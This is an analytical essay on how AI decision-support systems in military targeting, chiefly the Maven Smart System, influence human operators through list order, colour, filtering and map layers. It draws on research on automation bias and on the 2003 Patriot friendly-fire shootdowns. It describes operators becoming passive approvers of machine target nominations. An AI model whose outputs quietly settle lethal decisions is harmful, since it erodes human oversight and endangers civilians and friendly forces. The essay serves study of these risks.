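# Weak and strong hidden influence of machine analysis on human operators: when decision support becomes decision making

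## How machine analysis reaches the person who decides

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to find, sort or summarise information, or to recommend actions, while leaving the formal decision to a person. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such systems to process drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports, and increasingly to propose responses to what they find. The operator is the analyst, targeting officer or commander who uses the output. Because operators see much of the battlefield through the software, it can affect a decision without their knowing, or without their being able to tell how large the effect was or what it was based on. This is hidden influence. It is weak when it changes the probability of a decision but the operator's own evidence can still settle the matter. It is strong when it settles the decision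 in practice, whatever contrary evidence the operator has or could get.

Computers have helped soldiers make decisions for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules and always returns the same answer for the same input, and a navigator can check it by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role in the decision, when in many cases the software seems to reduce that role.

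### From the sensor to the approval

Information reaches a military decision through two routines, the intelligence cycle and the targeting cycle. In the intelligence cycle, someone asks a question, collectors gather material, specialists turn it into usable form, analysts interpret it, and the result goes to whoever asked, whose next question starts the cycle again. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several countries' published doctrine on the targeting cycle into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, staffs run these phases out of order and sometimes all at once. Force is used in the execution phase, but the decision to use it may have begun well before then.

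A drone might film a lorry parked under trees, which may or may not be a missile launcher. Reviewing such footage is now harder than collecting it, because sensors produce far more than people can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Much of this material would go unexamined if machines did not analyse it.

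The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in pictures, marks and labels the lorry, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. The detection is then joined to other data, such as a radar track, a phone call from the same clearing and last week's report about the road. This step is called fusion. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in an interview cited by CSIS that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and about 3 percent analysing it. Software now does much of the joining and puts the result on one map.

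If the lorry still looks like a launcher, somebody nominates it as a target. A target nomination is a proposal to attack a person or object, made before verification and approval. Software can act at this stage too. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that generate lists of people by correlation, so a person becomes a possible target because their pattern of daily life resembles that of existing suspects.

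The next step is to check that the nomination identified the lorry correctly and that the lorry is still there. Software can keep its location up to date. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone data to alert its operators when a target they have already chosen is at a given place. A legal adviser then considers the proposed attack, perhaps with a machine-made estimate of the harm to nearby civilians, and officers choose a weapon. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. Finally, a commander approves or refuses the attack.

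Officials tend to describe this process by its final step. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI in combat over Iran and said that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Even if they do, that reveals little about who decided what, because by the time a commander considers whether to strike a lorry, software may have picked it out of the footage, labelled it, linked it to a phone call and moved it up a list.

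### Four functions, each with its own setting

The standard tool for describing how machine analysis reaches the person who decides comes from engineering psychology and predates current systems. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split any task into four functions that a designer can automate separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They combined these with a ten-point scale of automation. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it narrows the options, suggests one, or acts unless a person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, it acts alone and ignores the person.

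The scheme is useful because it describes automation stage by stage instead of classing a whole system as automated or not. In the lorry example, a drone that follows a pre-set search pattern automates part of acquisition. The model that draws a box around the lorry and the software that links it to a phone call automate analysis. A ranked list of aircraft that could hit it automates part of selection. Carrying out the attack may remain wholly manual. A staff that says a human decides and an engineer who calls the arrangement heavily automated could both be right.

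Software can support a decision at one step and make it at another. An analyst who reviews detections accepts or rejects each box the model draws, but does not review what the model missed. If the model misses a lorry and no one has time to watch the raw video, the model has in effect decided that the lorry is not a target, without anyone approving that decision. Blanchard and Bruun make a related point about prioritisation: a system that ranks targets affects which ones the user sees and concentrates on. To the commander the system only gives advice, but its output may be final for an item low on the list.

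Automation can also extend to delivering the analysis to the person who decides. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir’s Maven AI as a core military system* quotes Frank Whitworth, who led the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, on a plan to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, with no people involved in preparing or distributing it. 3DTested is a minor technology site and the statement was a forecast, so it is poor evidence that the practice exists. It does show an official proposing to fully automate analysis and delivery while a person still decides what to do with the product.

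### Information, recommendations and weapons

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of decision-support systems. The systems describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions by nominating a target or presenting a best course of action. One system may do any or all of these. The difference between supplying information and recommending matters for the operator, because a recommendation proposes a particular choice, and the operator may then need a reason to reject it.

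The line between information and recommendation is easier to draw in a design document than in practice. When orders permit attacks on launchers, labeling an object a "launcher" comes close to recommending an attack on it. An alert from "Where's Daddy?" is formally information about a person's location, but it goes to people who have that person on a target list.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. People still decide, in advance and in general terms, what type of object it may attack, in what area and for how long. Its mistakes therefore cause harm directly, whereas a false output from a decision-support system harms no one until a person believes it and acts on it. Protection against that error depends on the person, who must be able to doubt the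 output and have some means of checking it.

These arrangements are usually described by the human's position relative to a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve any action based on the system's output before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one is in a position to intervene. A single machine can switch between these arrangements. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. So whether a given Patriot counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon depends on its setting and its crew's orders.

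Terms such as "in the loop" specify where a person can veto a decision, but not how well they use that veto. A person who approves after studying the video is in the loop, and so is one who approves because the screen is green and forty more items are waiting. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator can become a passive approver of the system's recommendations. The formal arrangement stays the same when this happens.

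### Following too readily, and refusing too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of one, instead of checking available evidence. Other definitions focus on the operator's attitude. Ingvild Bode, quoted by Blanchard and Bruun, describes people placing more confidence and trust in automated outputs than in their own critical thinking. A definition based on behavior is easier to test because an experimenter can record whether someone looked at the evidence but can only ask about trust.

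The field's distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission comes from research on aircraft cockpits, much of it by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the model leaves a lorry unmarked, and the analyst moves on without flagging it, even though it is visible in the frame. In an error of commission, the operator does what the machine indicates despite evidence against it. An analyst makes this error when the model labels a farm vehicle as a launcher and the analyst confirms the label without opening a clearer image that is one click away.

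A wrong decision made with a machine's help is not always automation bias. If the clearer image did not exist, the analyst who trusted the label was unlucky or badly equipped. If the model is right more often than the analyst, following it may be the best available policy, even though it will sometimes lead to errors that look foolish afterwards.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often went back to a human forecaster, even when they had also watched the algorithm do better. In the lorry example, an analyst who saw the model call a haystack a tank on Monday might dismiss its correct detections for the rest of the week. Civilians can also be harmed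 if the analyst dismisses a warning that they are in the building.

### What the Maven Smart System shows its user

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence, targeting and a growing share of command work. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to Lawfare, units at first fed Maven's detections into whatever program they already used to watch drone video, and in 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations on a dedicated display. The prototype by Palantir, a data-integration company, largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. "Maven" can still mean the wider programme, which includes the target-recognition models that feed the system.

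The user works from a map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by Katrina Manson cited by CSIS, and the number has since grown. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target and sees which aircraft or other weapons are near enough to strike it. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank these options, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects through the sensor feeds in the same program.

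In Parasuraman and his co-authors' terms, the yellow box belongs to analysis and the ranked list to selection, and they are a few clicks apart. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work once took eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". He was describing waste, and he was mostly right. But each transfer also put the item in front of someone who might have questioned it, and merging the systems removes those chances unless the designers put them back. CSIS write that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement, but they give figures for the speed and not for the judgement.

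Palantir's documentation lists six basic capabilities: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning and execution, computer-vision detections, machine-assisted disclosure (which helps staff decide what they may share with allies) and generative AI. The generative AI uses large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions that call on a language model. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors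 and recommended next steps, so an operator reading those recommendations would be relying on two models' interpretation of the video.

The language model that does this work has changed within the year. Anthropic's Claude had powered these functions until the company and the Pentagon fell out over restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, later said the same of the Pentagon generally and added that the change had no operational impact. Michael said Maven users had tried OpenAI's ChatGPT,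 which they liked better than Claude, and xAI's Grok, which they found much faster. Both men had a stake in the switch going well, so while their statements are good evidence that Claude is gone from Maven, they are rather weak evidence that the change had no operational impact.

More people now depend on the platform. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) cites an official's count that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. When the model changes, these users' screens may look much the same. Lauren Kahn, who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition, because people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while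 its replacement made new ones. Power users would be the most exposed, because they had learned to work around the old model's weaknesses.

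## What makes an influence hidden

An analyst may keep checking Maven's summaries for Claude's usual mistakes after another model has replaced Claude. She knows that software is influencing her but is wrong about which model wrote the summaries. Her colleague may never have considered that the order of items in a summary affects him. Both influences are hidden, but telling everyone that the model has changed would help only the first analyst. The most careful work on this difference comes from philosophers writing about advertisements and ride-hailing apps.

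### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. It starts from two ways of influencing a decision, changing a person's options or changing how the person understands them. A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can argue that summer customers shop late, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and decide whether working late is worth it. If she threatens to fire anyone who leaves early, she coerces them by removing every acceptable option but one. Coerced people still understand their situation and can explain afterwards why they gave in, whereas manipulated people cannot fully explain their decision because they did not know about part of what influenced it.

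In the case of the lorry under the trees, a colleague who points out that no farm vehicle has a wheelbase that long is persuading the analyst. A superior who threatens her career unless she confirms the label is coercing her. If she confirms the label more readily because it appears in bold type, without knowing that the type affects her decision, the influence is neither persuasion nor coercion.

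Deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, is one of several tools of manipulation, and true statements can be another. Minnesota once tried to raise tax compliance by telling residents, accurately, that 90 percent of them paid. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state phrased it, because its purpose may have been hidden. Similarly, every item on an analyst's screen can be accurate while the arrangement favours one conclusion.

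An influence can be hidden even when its result is good. Suppose a man's friends know that he wants to drink less, and secretly fill his social media feed with articles about the calories in alcohol. He stays sober, as he wished, but does not know that his friends influenced him. Similarly, a display has a hidden influence if it steers analysts towards correct identifications without their noticing. The display may be excellent, but its users will not know when to stop relying on it.

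### Nudges, and two objections to hiddenness

Hidden influence has much in common with what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a "nudge". A nudge is any aspect of the "choice architecture", the setting in which people choose, that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Their example is a cafeteria, where customers are more likely to take the food within easy reach. Some food has to go there, so every cafeteria has a choice architecture. Software has one too, since something has to come first in a list.

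The definition covers nudges whether or not the chooser notices them, and critics have objected to this. According to *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?* (Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino, 2023), the philosopher Luc Bovens worried about nudging that "works in the dark" and so bypasses the person. Susser and colleagues answer that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. They consider a nutrition label harmless because shoppers understand why it is there and it helps them deliberate.

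The idea of a nudge fits targeting poorly in two further ways. First, a nudge leaves every option open, but an option on the fourth page of a list is barely available to someone with forty seconds to choose. Second, Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges largely as a way to help people choose better for themselves, whereas an analyst who decides whether a lorry is a launcher is choosing for whoever is inside it. Her loss of autonomy, which mostly concerns the philosophers, is therefore a smaller worry than the chance that she is wrong.

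Sunstein doubts that hiddenness can define manipulation, because it is unclear what would have to be disclosed. A government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, for example, might also have to explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it would not, because people never know everything that affects them and get by on reliable assumptions. A smoker can guess that health officials want to inform and disgust her. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, her assumption would be false, and the influence would be hidden in the sense that matters for manipulation.

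This reply is useful for military displays because it shifts attention from the inner workings of the software to what an operator reasonably assumes about the screen, for instance that the top item is the most urgent, that red is worse than amber, or that the map shows what the headquarters knows. Some of these assumptions will be false on some systems, and one can check which ones are.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also disputes the definition, arguing that manipulation need not be hidden. In one case, a woman called Zaire, an expert in online marketing, starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Hiddenness is also not sufficient for manipulation. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but nobody would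 call the nurse manipulative.

Susser and colleagues answer cases of open manipulation by arguing that pressure the target cannot resist is coercion, and that a target who can resist but gives way has followed bad reasons of her own accord. This fits Zaire badly, because nobody has threatened her and it is hard to say what reason the advertisements gave her. Klenk seems to have the better argument about the word "manipulation". In practice, an operator can notice an influence and still not be free of it.

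### Four things an operator may not see

An operator may be unaware that the machine analysis is influencing her. She may know about the influence but not the data or rule behind it. She may be unable to tell how much it affected her. Or she may not know which alternatives it removed before she started to choose.

When a machine draws a yellow box around a vehicle, the operator sees the box but usually not the basis for it. In the University of Amsterdam interview *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock describes a classifier that was very good at telling wolves from dogs but turned out to rely on the snow in the background. Similarly, if a model had learned that launchers tend to stand on gravel, a box it drew around a lorry because of the gravel would look the same as one it drew because of the lorry's chassis.

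The order of a list is easier to miss, because an analyst who sees the items may not think of their sequence as an influence. Suppose the software sorts detections by time of arrival and she takes the order for a ranking by threat. She then gives her best attention to the latest arrivals. A heading that reads "newest first" would correct her mistake about the order, but she still would not know that the software found sixty-three detections and the list shows only fifty.

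A map's default layers can influence an operator without her noticing. A map might open with suspected enemy positions switched on and the layer for clinics and schools switched off. Nothing on it is false, and the missing layer is one click away. But nothing on the screen shows that a layer is missing, so an operator who does not know it exists has no reason to look for it. She may never consider an alternative that seeing the layer would have brought to mind, such as waiting until evening or choosing another road.

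Suppose the software gives the lorry a score of 0.82 and prints it in red. The operator sees both the number and the colour, and the manual may explain exactly how the software computes the score, but she cannot tell how much each one influenced her. If she approves the nomination, she will probably say that the score was high, though she might have asked for another look if the same figure had been grey. The only way to find out is to show red scores to some operators and grey ones to others, and compare how often they approve. This gives an average for the group but does not show whether the colour changed her decision. Somebody in the organisation could look up the basis of a list or the layers missing from a map, but nobody, including the designer, knows the size of an influence until someone runs the comparison.

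### Whether anyone has to intend it

If nobody meant the red to matter, Susser and colleagues would say there was no manipulation, because in their view someone must intend the influence to be hidden. People expect some causes of their behaviour to escape them, and can live with that. But they do not expect other people to meddle secretly in their decisions, and should not have to put up with it.

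Klenk's account of manipulation does not require the influence to be hidden, but it does require a manipulator. A person manipulates another when he wants her to do, think or feel something and chooses a method of getting her to do so without caring whether it reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk calls this careless influence. Under this definition, whether a designer acted manipulatively depends on why he designed the screen as he did, even if the resulting screens are identical. A designer who chose red because trials showed that operators approved red items faster, and who cared about nothing else, acted manipulatively. A designer who chose red to help operators find the items with the strongest evidence did not. Nor did one who took it from the company's standard palette, because he was not trying to influence anybody.

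Other writers attribute hidden influence to a system's design and use, which can produce it without anyone intending to. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that users stop noticing a tool that works well, and normally notice it again when something goes wrong. Radiologists, for example, learn to recognise when a patient has stopped holding their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan. AI systems mostly lack such signs because a wrong output looks like a right one, so the user has no cue to stop relying on the system and question it. They also argue that long use can change a person's professional values without the person noticing.

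An American targeting rule shows how an innocent design can have this kind of effect. For some years commanders worked with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", and a strike expected to kill more civilians than that number needed approval from a higher level. The number determined who had to approve a strike, and whether the expected deaths were lawful was a separate question. But a commander with a limit of ten who reads an estimate of eight could easily start to regard eight deaths as acceptable, even though the rule was not intended to have that effect.

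It is reasonable to require evidence of intention before accusing someone of manipulation, but hidden influence concerns how a decision came about and can occur even when everyone involved acted in good faith. One objection is that, without intention, the category would include every influence. Pedrazzoli and colleagues grant that any artefact influences behaviour somehow; even the rounded tips of a pair of scissors make it less likely that someone will use them as a weapon. They reserve "digital nudge" for more deliberate influence, and one definition they cite requires an "intended and goal-oriented" element. The appeal to reliable assumptions limits the category without requiring intention. If a display uses red to mark recently updated records and the operator reasonably reads it as danger, the display has misled her about something that bears on her decision, whatever its designer intended.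 The hum of the air conditioning may affect her too, but it doesn't count as hidden influence because she wasn't relying on it for information.

### What seems reasonable to a commander

Lawyers have taken up the idea because international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, relies on judgement at crucial points. A commander must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause "excessive" civilian harm, but no formula determines what those words require in a given case. Courts and lawyers instead ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time.

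Woodcock's doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), uses the vocabulary of nudging to describe this influence. Commanders may keep the power to decide, she writes, while decision-support systems "enable and constrain the choice architectures within which decisions are made". She describes three effects: the systems change the context in which commanders understand the facts, introduce numbers into qualitative standards, and reshape legal categories through statistics. The last is the least obvious. If software sorts people into likely fighters and likely civilians every day, its users may gradually come to define "civilian" by the software's criteria. She told the University of Amsterdam that a middle-aged man walking down a road is more likely to be identified as a target than a woman on the same road.

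Klaudia Klonowska's *Designing for Reasonableness* (Lieber Institute, 2024) describes how software may go through thousands of photographs and show analysts only the few in which it has recognised a "military missile vehicle". This selection determines what the analysts will pay attention to. The sensors also leave gaps, because satellites pass at intervals, drones come down to recharge and heavy rain interrupts sound recordings. Klonowska argues that reasonableness is the product of a whole network of analysts, procedures and machines, whereas lawyers have usually treated it as a quality of the commander's mind, a matter of training, experience and good faith. On this view, a commander can act in good faith on information that the software has already shaped.

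This makes the legal test partly circular, because the test is whether the commander made sensible use of the information available, and the software helped determine what was available. Woodcock concludes that system errors can become reasonable, since a commander cannot foresee a particular error in a system whose workings he cannot see. One response, which Klonowska attributes to Asaf Lubin, is to apply the standard of reasonableness to the intelligence analyst instead of the commander. But the analyst may be looking at the same filtered photographs, and would then have the same problem.

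Commanders have always depended on what others chose to show them. A staff officer who leaves a village off a sketch map also shapes what seems reasonable, and Klonowska concedes that reasonableness has arguably never been the work of one mind alone. Software differs mostly in that it filters more material and is harder to question, whereas a commander can call in the staff officer and ask him why he left something out. Both scholars make a good case that software could shift the standard of reasonableness, but their argument is legal and conceptual, and they do not measure how much any commander's judgement has changed.

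Klonowska suggests that systems offering several courses of action may encourage commanders to reflect and object, while systems offering one are more likely to discourage this. That sounds right, but three options that are all air strikes, differing in aircraft and timing, may give the commander a feeling of having chosen even though the option of not striking never appears. Her thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), which draws on interviews with military practitioners, examines the confidence scores that developers add to increase users' trust. A score can inform an operator about the system's reliability, but it can also raise the operator's trust whether or not the system is reliable, and the operator may not be able to tell which is happening.

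### Would she decide differently if told?

A simple test for hidden influence is whether the operator would decide differently if she were told about the influence beforehand. If she would, the influence was hidden and it mattered. Part of the test's appeal is its link to responsibility, because a decision she would change on learning of the influence hardly seems to be hers. The test also catches the most obvious cases. For example, an analyst who learns that her list is sorted by time of arrival will probably go back and read the rest of it.

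The test fails when an influence persists after it has been disclosed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently pointing arrowheads still look unequal to people who have just measured them. Zaire fully understood the advertisements, and they worked on her anyway. Suppose an operator learns that red makes people approve more often, resolves to ignore the colour, and approves the lorry just as she would have before. By this test, nothing was hidden. Yet she did not know that the colour affected her until the briefing, and she still cannot say by how much.

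Her decision might also stay the same because the evidence was overwhelming. Susser and colleagues allow that a person can be manipulated and still do what she would have done anyway. The influence was then hidden and made no difference to the outcome, but the test cannot distinguish this case from that of the operator who tried to ignore the red and failed.

The test can also go wrong in the other direction, because disclosure is itself an influence. Pedrazzoli and colleagues note that telling people they are dealing with an AI can trigger automation bias in some and algorithm aversion in others. If an analyst withdraws her approval on learning that a model wrote the summary, the test can't show whether she has recognised an influence she had missed or simply dislikes machines.

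It can also be hard to decide what to tell the operator. The notice "The software filtered this list" tells her that there was an influence, but not what rule the filter used, how it affected her or what the thirteen missing items were. Showing her everything the filter removed would bring back the volume of material that made the filter necessary. These problems matter when choosing a remedy, but they don't change the definition: whether an influence is hidden depends on what the operator knew when she decided. If the influence comes from a colour or a position on a list, telling her about it may not help, and the designer may have to change the screen.

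## What separates a weak influence from a strong one

A red score may incline an operator to approve a lorry. If she still refuses after opening a sharp photograph of a hay trailer, the colour's influence is weak. If she approves despite the photograph, or never opens it because of the red score, the influence is strong.

### Three tests of strength

A size test compares how often operators approve when they see the machine's output and when they don't. A rise from 30 to 32 percent is small and a rise from 30 to 80 percent is large. A reversal test gives operators evidence that the output is wrong and counts how many change their decision. A search test records whether they look for such evidence when nobody gives it to them.

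An influence can be strong by one test and weak by another. Suppose the label "launcher" raises approvals from 10 to 70 percent among analysts who have only a blurred frame, and nearly all of them withdraw their approval when they see a clearer one. That influence is large and easy to reverse, as the influence of good information should be. Now suppose a filter drops a lorry that had a 3 percent chance of being nominated. The chance falls by only three points, but no evidence can restore it because the analyst doesn't know the lorry exists.

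The reversal and search tests give different results for an analyst who would change her mind at once if she saw the photograph but never opens it. An experimenter who hands her the photograph will conclude that the label has a weak influence on her. At her own desk, she could open the photograph with one click but doesn't, so the label determines her decision. Strong influence concerns what happens in practice, so the fairest reversal test uses only evidence that operators come across in their normal work. A laboratory test that supplies the evidence for them will tend to overstate their control.

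### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, use "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction. In weak automation bias, the user follows the machine's cue, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the user has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the first as negligence and the second as deference, meaning that the user treats the machine's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

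The distinction matches two explanations that psychologists have given for automation bias: people save effort by letting the machine's output replace their own checking, or they trust the machine more than its performance warrants and can therefore discount contrary evidence even after looking at it. On either explanation, evidence counts as accessible only if an operator with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. If an operator needs forty minutes to open the photograph and has only two, following the label is not automation bias in this sense.

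"Weak and strong hidden influence of machine analysis on human operators: when decision support becomes decision making" illustrates weak influence with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8 percent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. For strong influence, the paper cites Rosbach and colleagues, who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

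Weak and strong automation bias do not correspond to weak and strong influence. An analyst who confirms every label without opening a photograph shows weak automation bias, yet the label determines the outcome of every case, so its influence on her is strong. The pathologists supposedly showed strong automation bias, but they gave up their own view in only 12 percent of their estimates, so the machine's influence on their work as a whole was weak.

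Researchers also dispute how often people see contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. When a reviewer suggested that the pathologists may have been unsure of themselves and deferred rationally, Jovchevski and colleagues replied that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but accepts an AI's high-risk label, even though he knows that the AI's data contain too few people with similarly irregular incomes. The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust this output, but no such reason is known for the pathologists. If only the 38 harmful changes count as bias, whether a pathologist was biased depends on how the case turned out, and a split of 38 to 29 is close enough to even that it could be due to chance.

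A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence. Players first judged, from a partner's past choices, whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent of a control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44 percent of those who received AI advice to cooperate. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label therefore swayed many players who had already formed a contrary view, although 56 percent kept to their own judgement.

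In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested the same question and got the opposite result. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios with a car and a nuclear reactor gave −0.01 and 0.04. Since people showed no preference for the computer when both sources were equally visible, Skitka concluded that those who follow a wrong machine have mostly failed to check.

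Real operators, however, rarely have an exact reliability figure beside each source. The students in the aircraft scenario also fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges, so some people may discount contrary evidence even if the group on average does not. Failing to look at contrary evidence is better documented than discounting it, but the trust game gives reason to take discounting seriously too.

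### Pilots and engine fires

Jovchevski and colleagues introduce automation bias with a simulated engine fire, which Mosier, Palmer and Degani used in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) to compare paper and electronic checklists. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75 percent complied, "disregarding contradictory cockpit indicators", while 25 percent made the same error with a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages but reports only that the crews shut down "an engine". Skitka describes a choice between two damaged engines, with the automated monitor pointing to one and the traditional instruments to the other.

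A difference of 50 points is a large influence by the size test. It is less clear whether the pilots saw the contrary indicators and overrode them. "Disregarding" suggests that they did, but Mosier and colleagues concluded that making checklists more automatic would "discourage information gathering", which suggests that many never looked. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a large influence and of weak automation bias, but poor evidence of strong automation bias. Some crews would also have made the mistake without the automation, since 25 percent made it with the paper checklist.

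Asking pilots afterwards may not reveal whether they checked a machine's message before acting on it. In another simulation that Aviation Today describes, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot with such a memory would sincerely report that he had checked, so an experimenter has to record what he looks at during the simulation.

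Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation. So the same system can influence one operator strongly and another weakly.

Skitka's flight simulation, with 80 students, is the clearest case of people following a machine against available evidence. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges, which stayed on the same screen throughout, were always right. The aid gave six false instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. It also failed to announce six real events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18.

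### The aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators complied with these classifications even though they had seen that the system was unreliable and that some displays were incorrect. If so, this would be a case of strong automation bias.

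The official accounts support a weaker claim. Hawley reports that tests before the war had revealed the classification problem, but that the information never reached operator training. Crews instead learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The general who commissioned his study complained of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation", which sounds as if the crews didn't look, rather than that they looked and overrode what they saw. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had atrophied.

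Some evidence suggests that crews had reason for doubt. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a report based on the experiences of Robert Riggs, a television journalist embedded with a Patriot battery, in which the computer "starts creating false targets" and leaves its operators wondering. But an American F-16 had attacked Riggs's battery by mistake, and the account does not establish what the crews who shot down the two aircraft had seen.

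Those crews may have had little evidence with which to question the classification. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly", and that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone" because it had limited links to other radars and headquarters. The operating protocol was largely automatic. In an essay for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, Hawley counts Patriot among the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat, meaning lethal force with little direct human oversight. The crew of such a system mainly decides whether to stop it, and needs a reason to do so.

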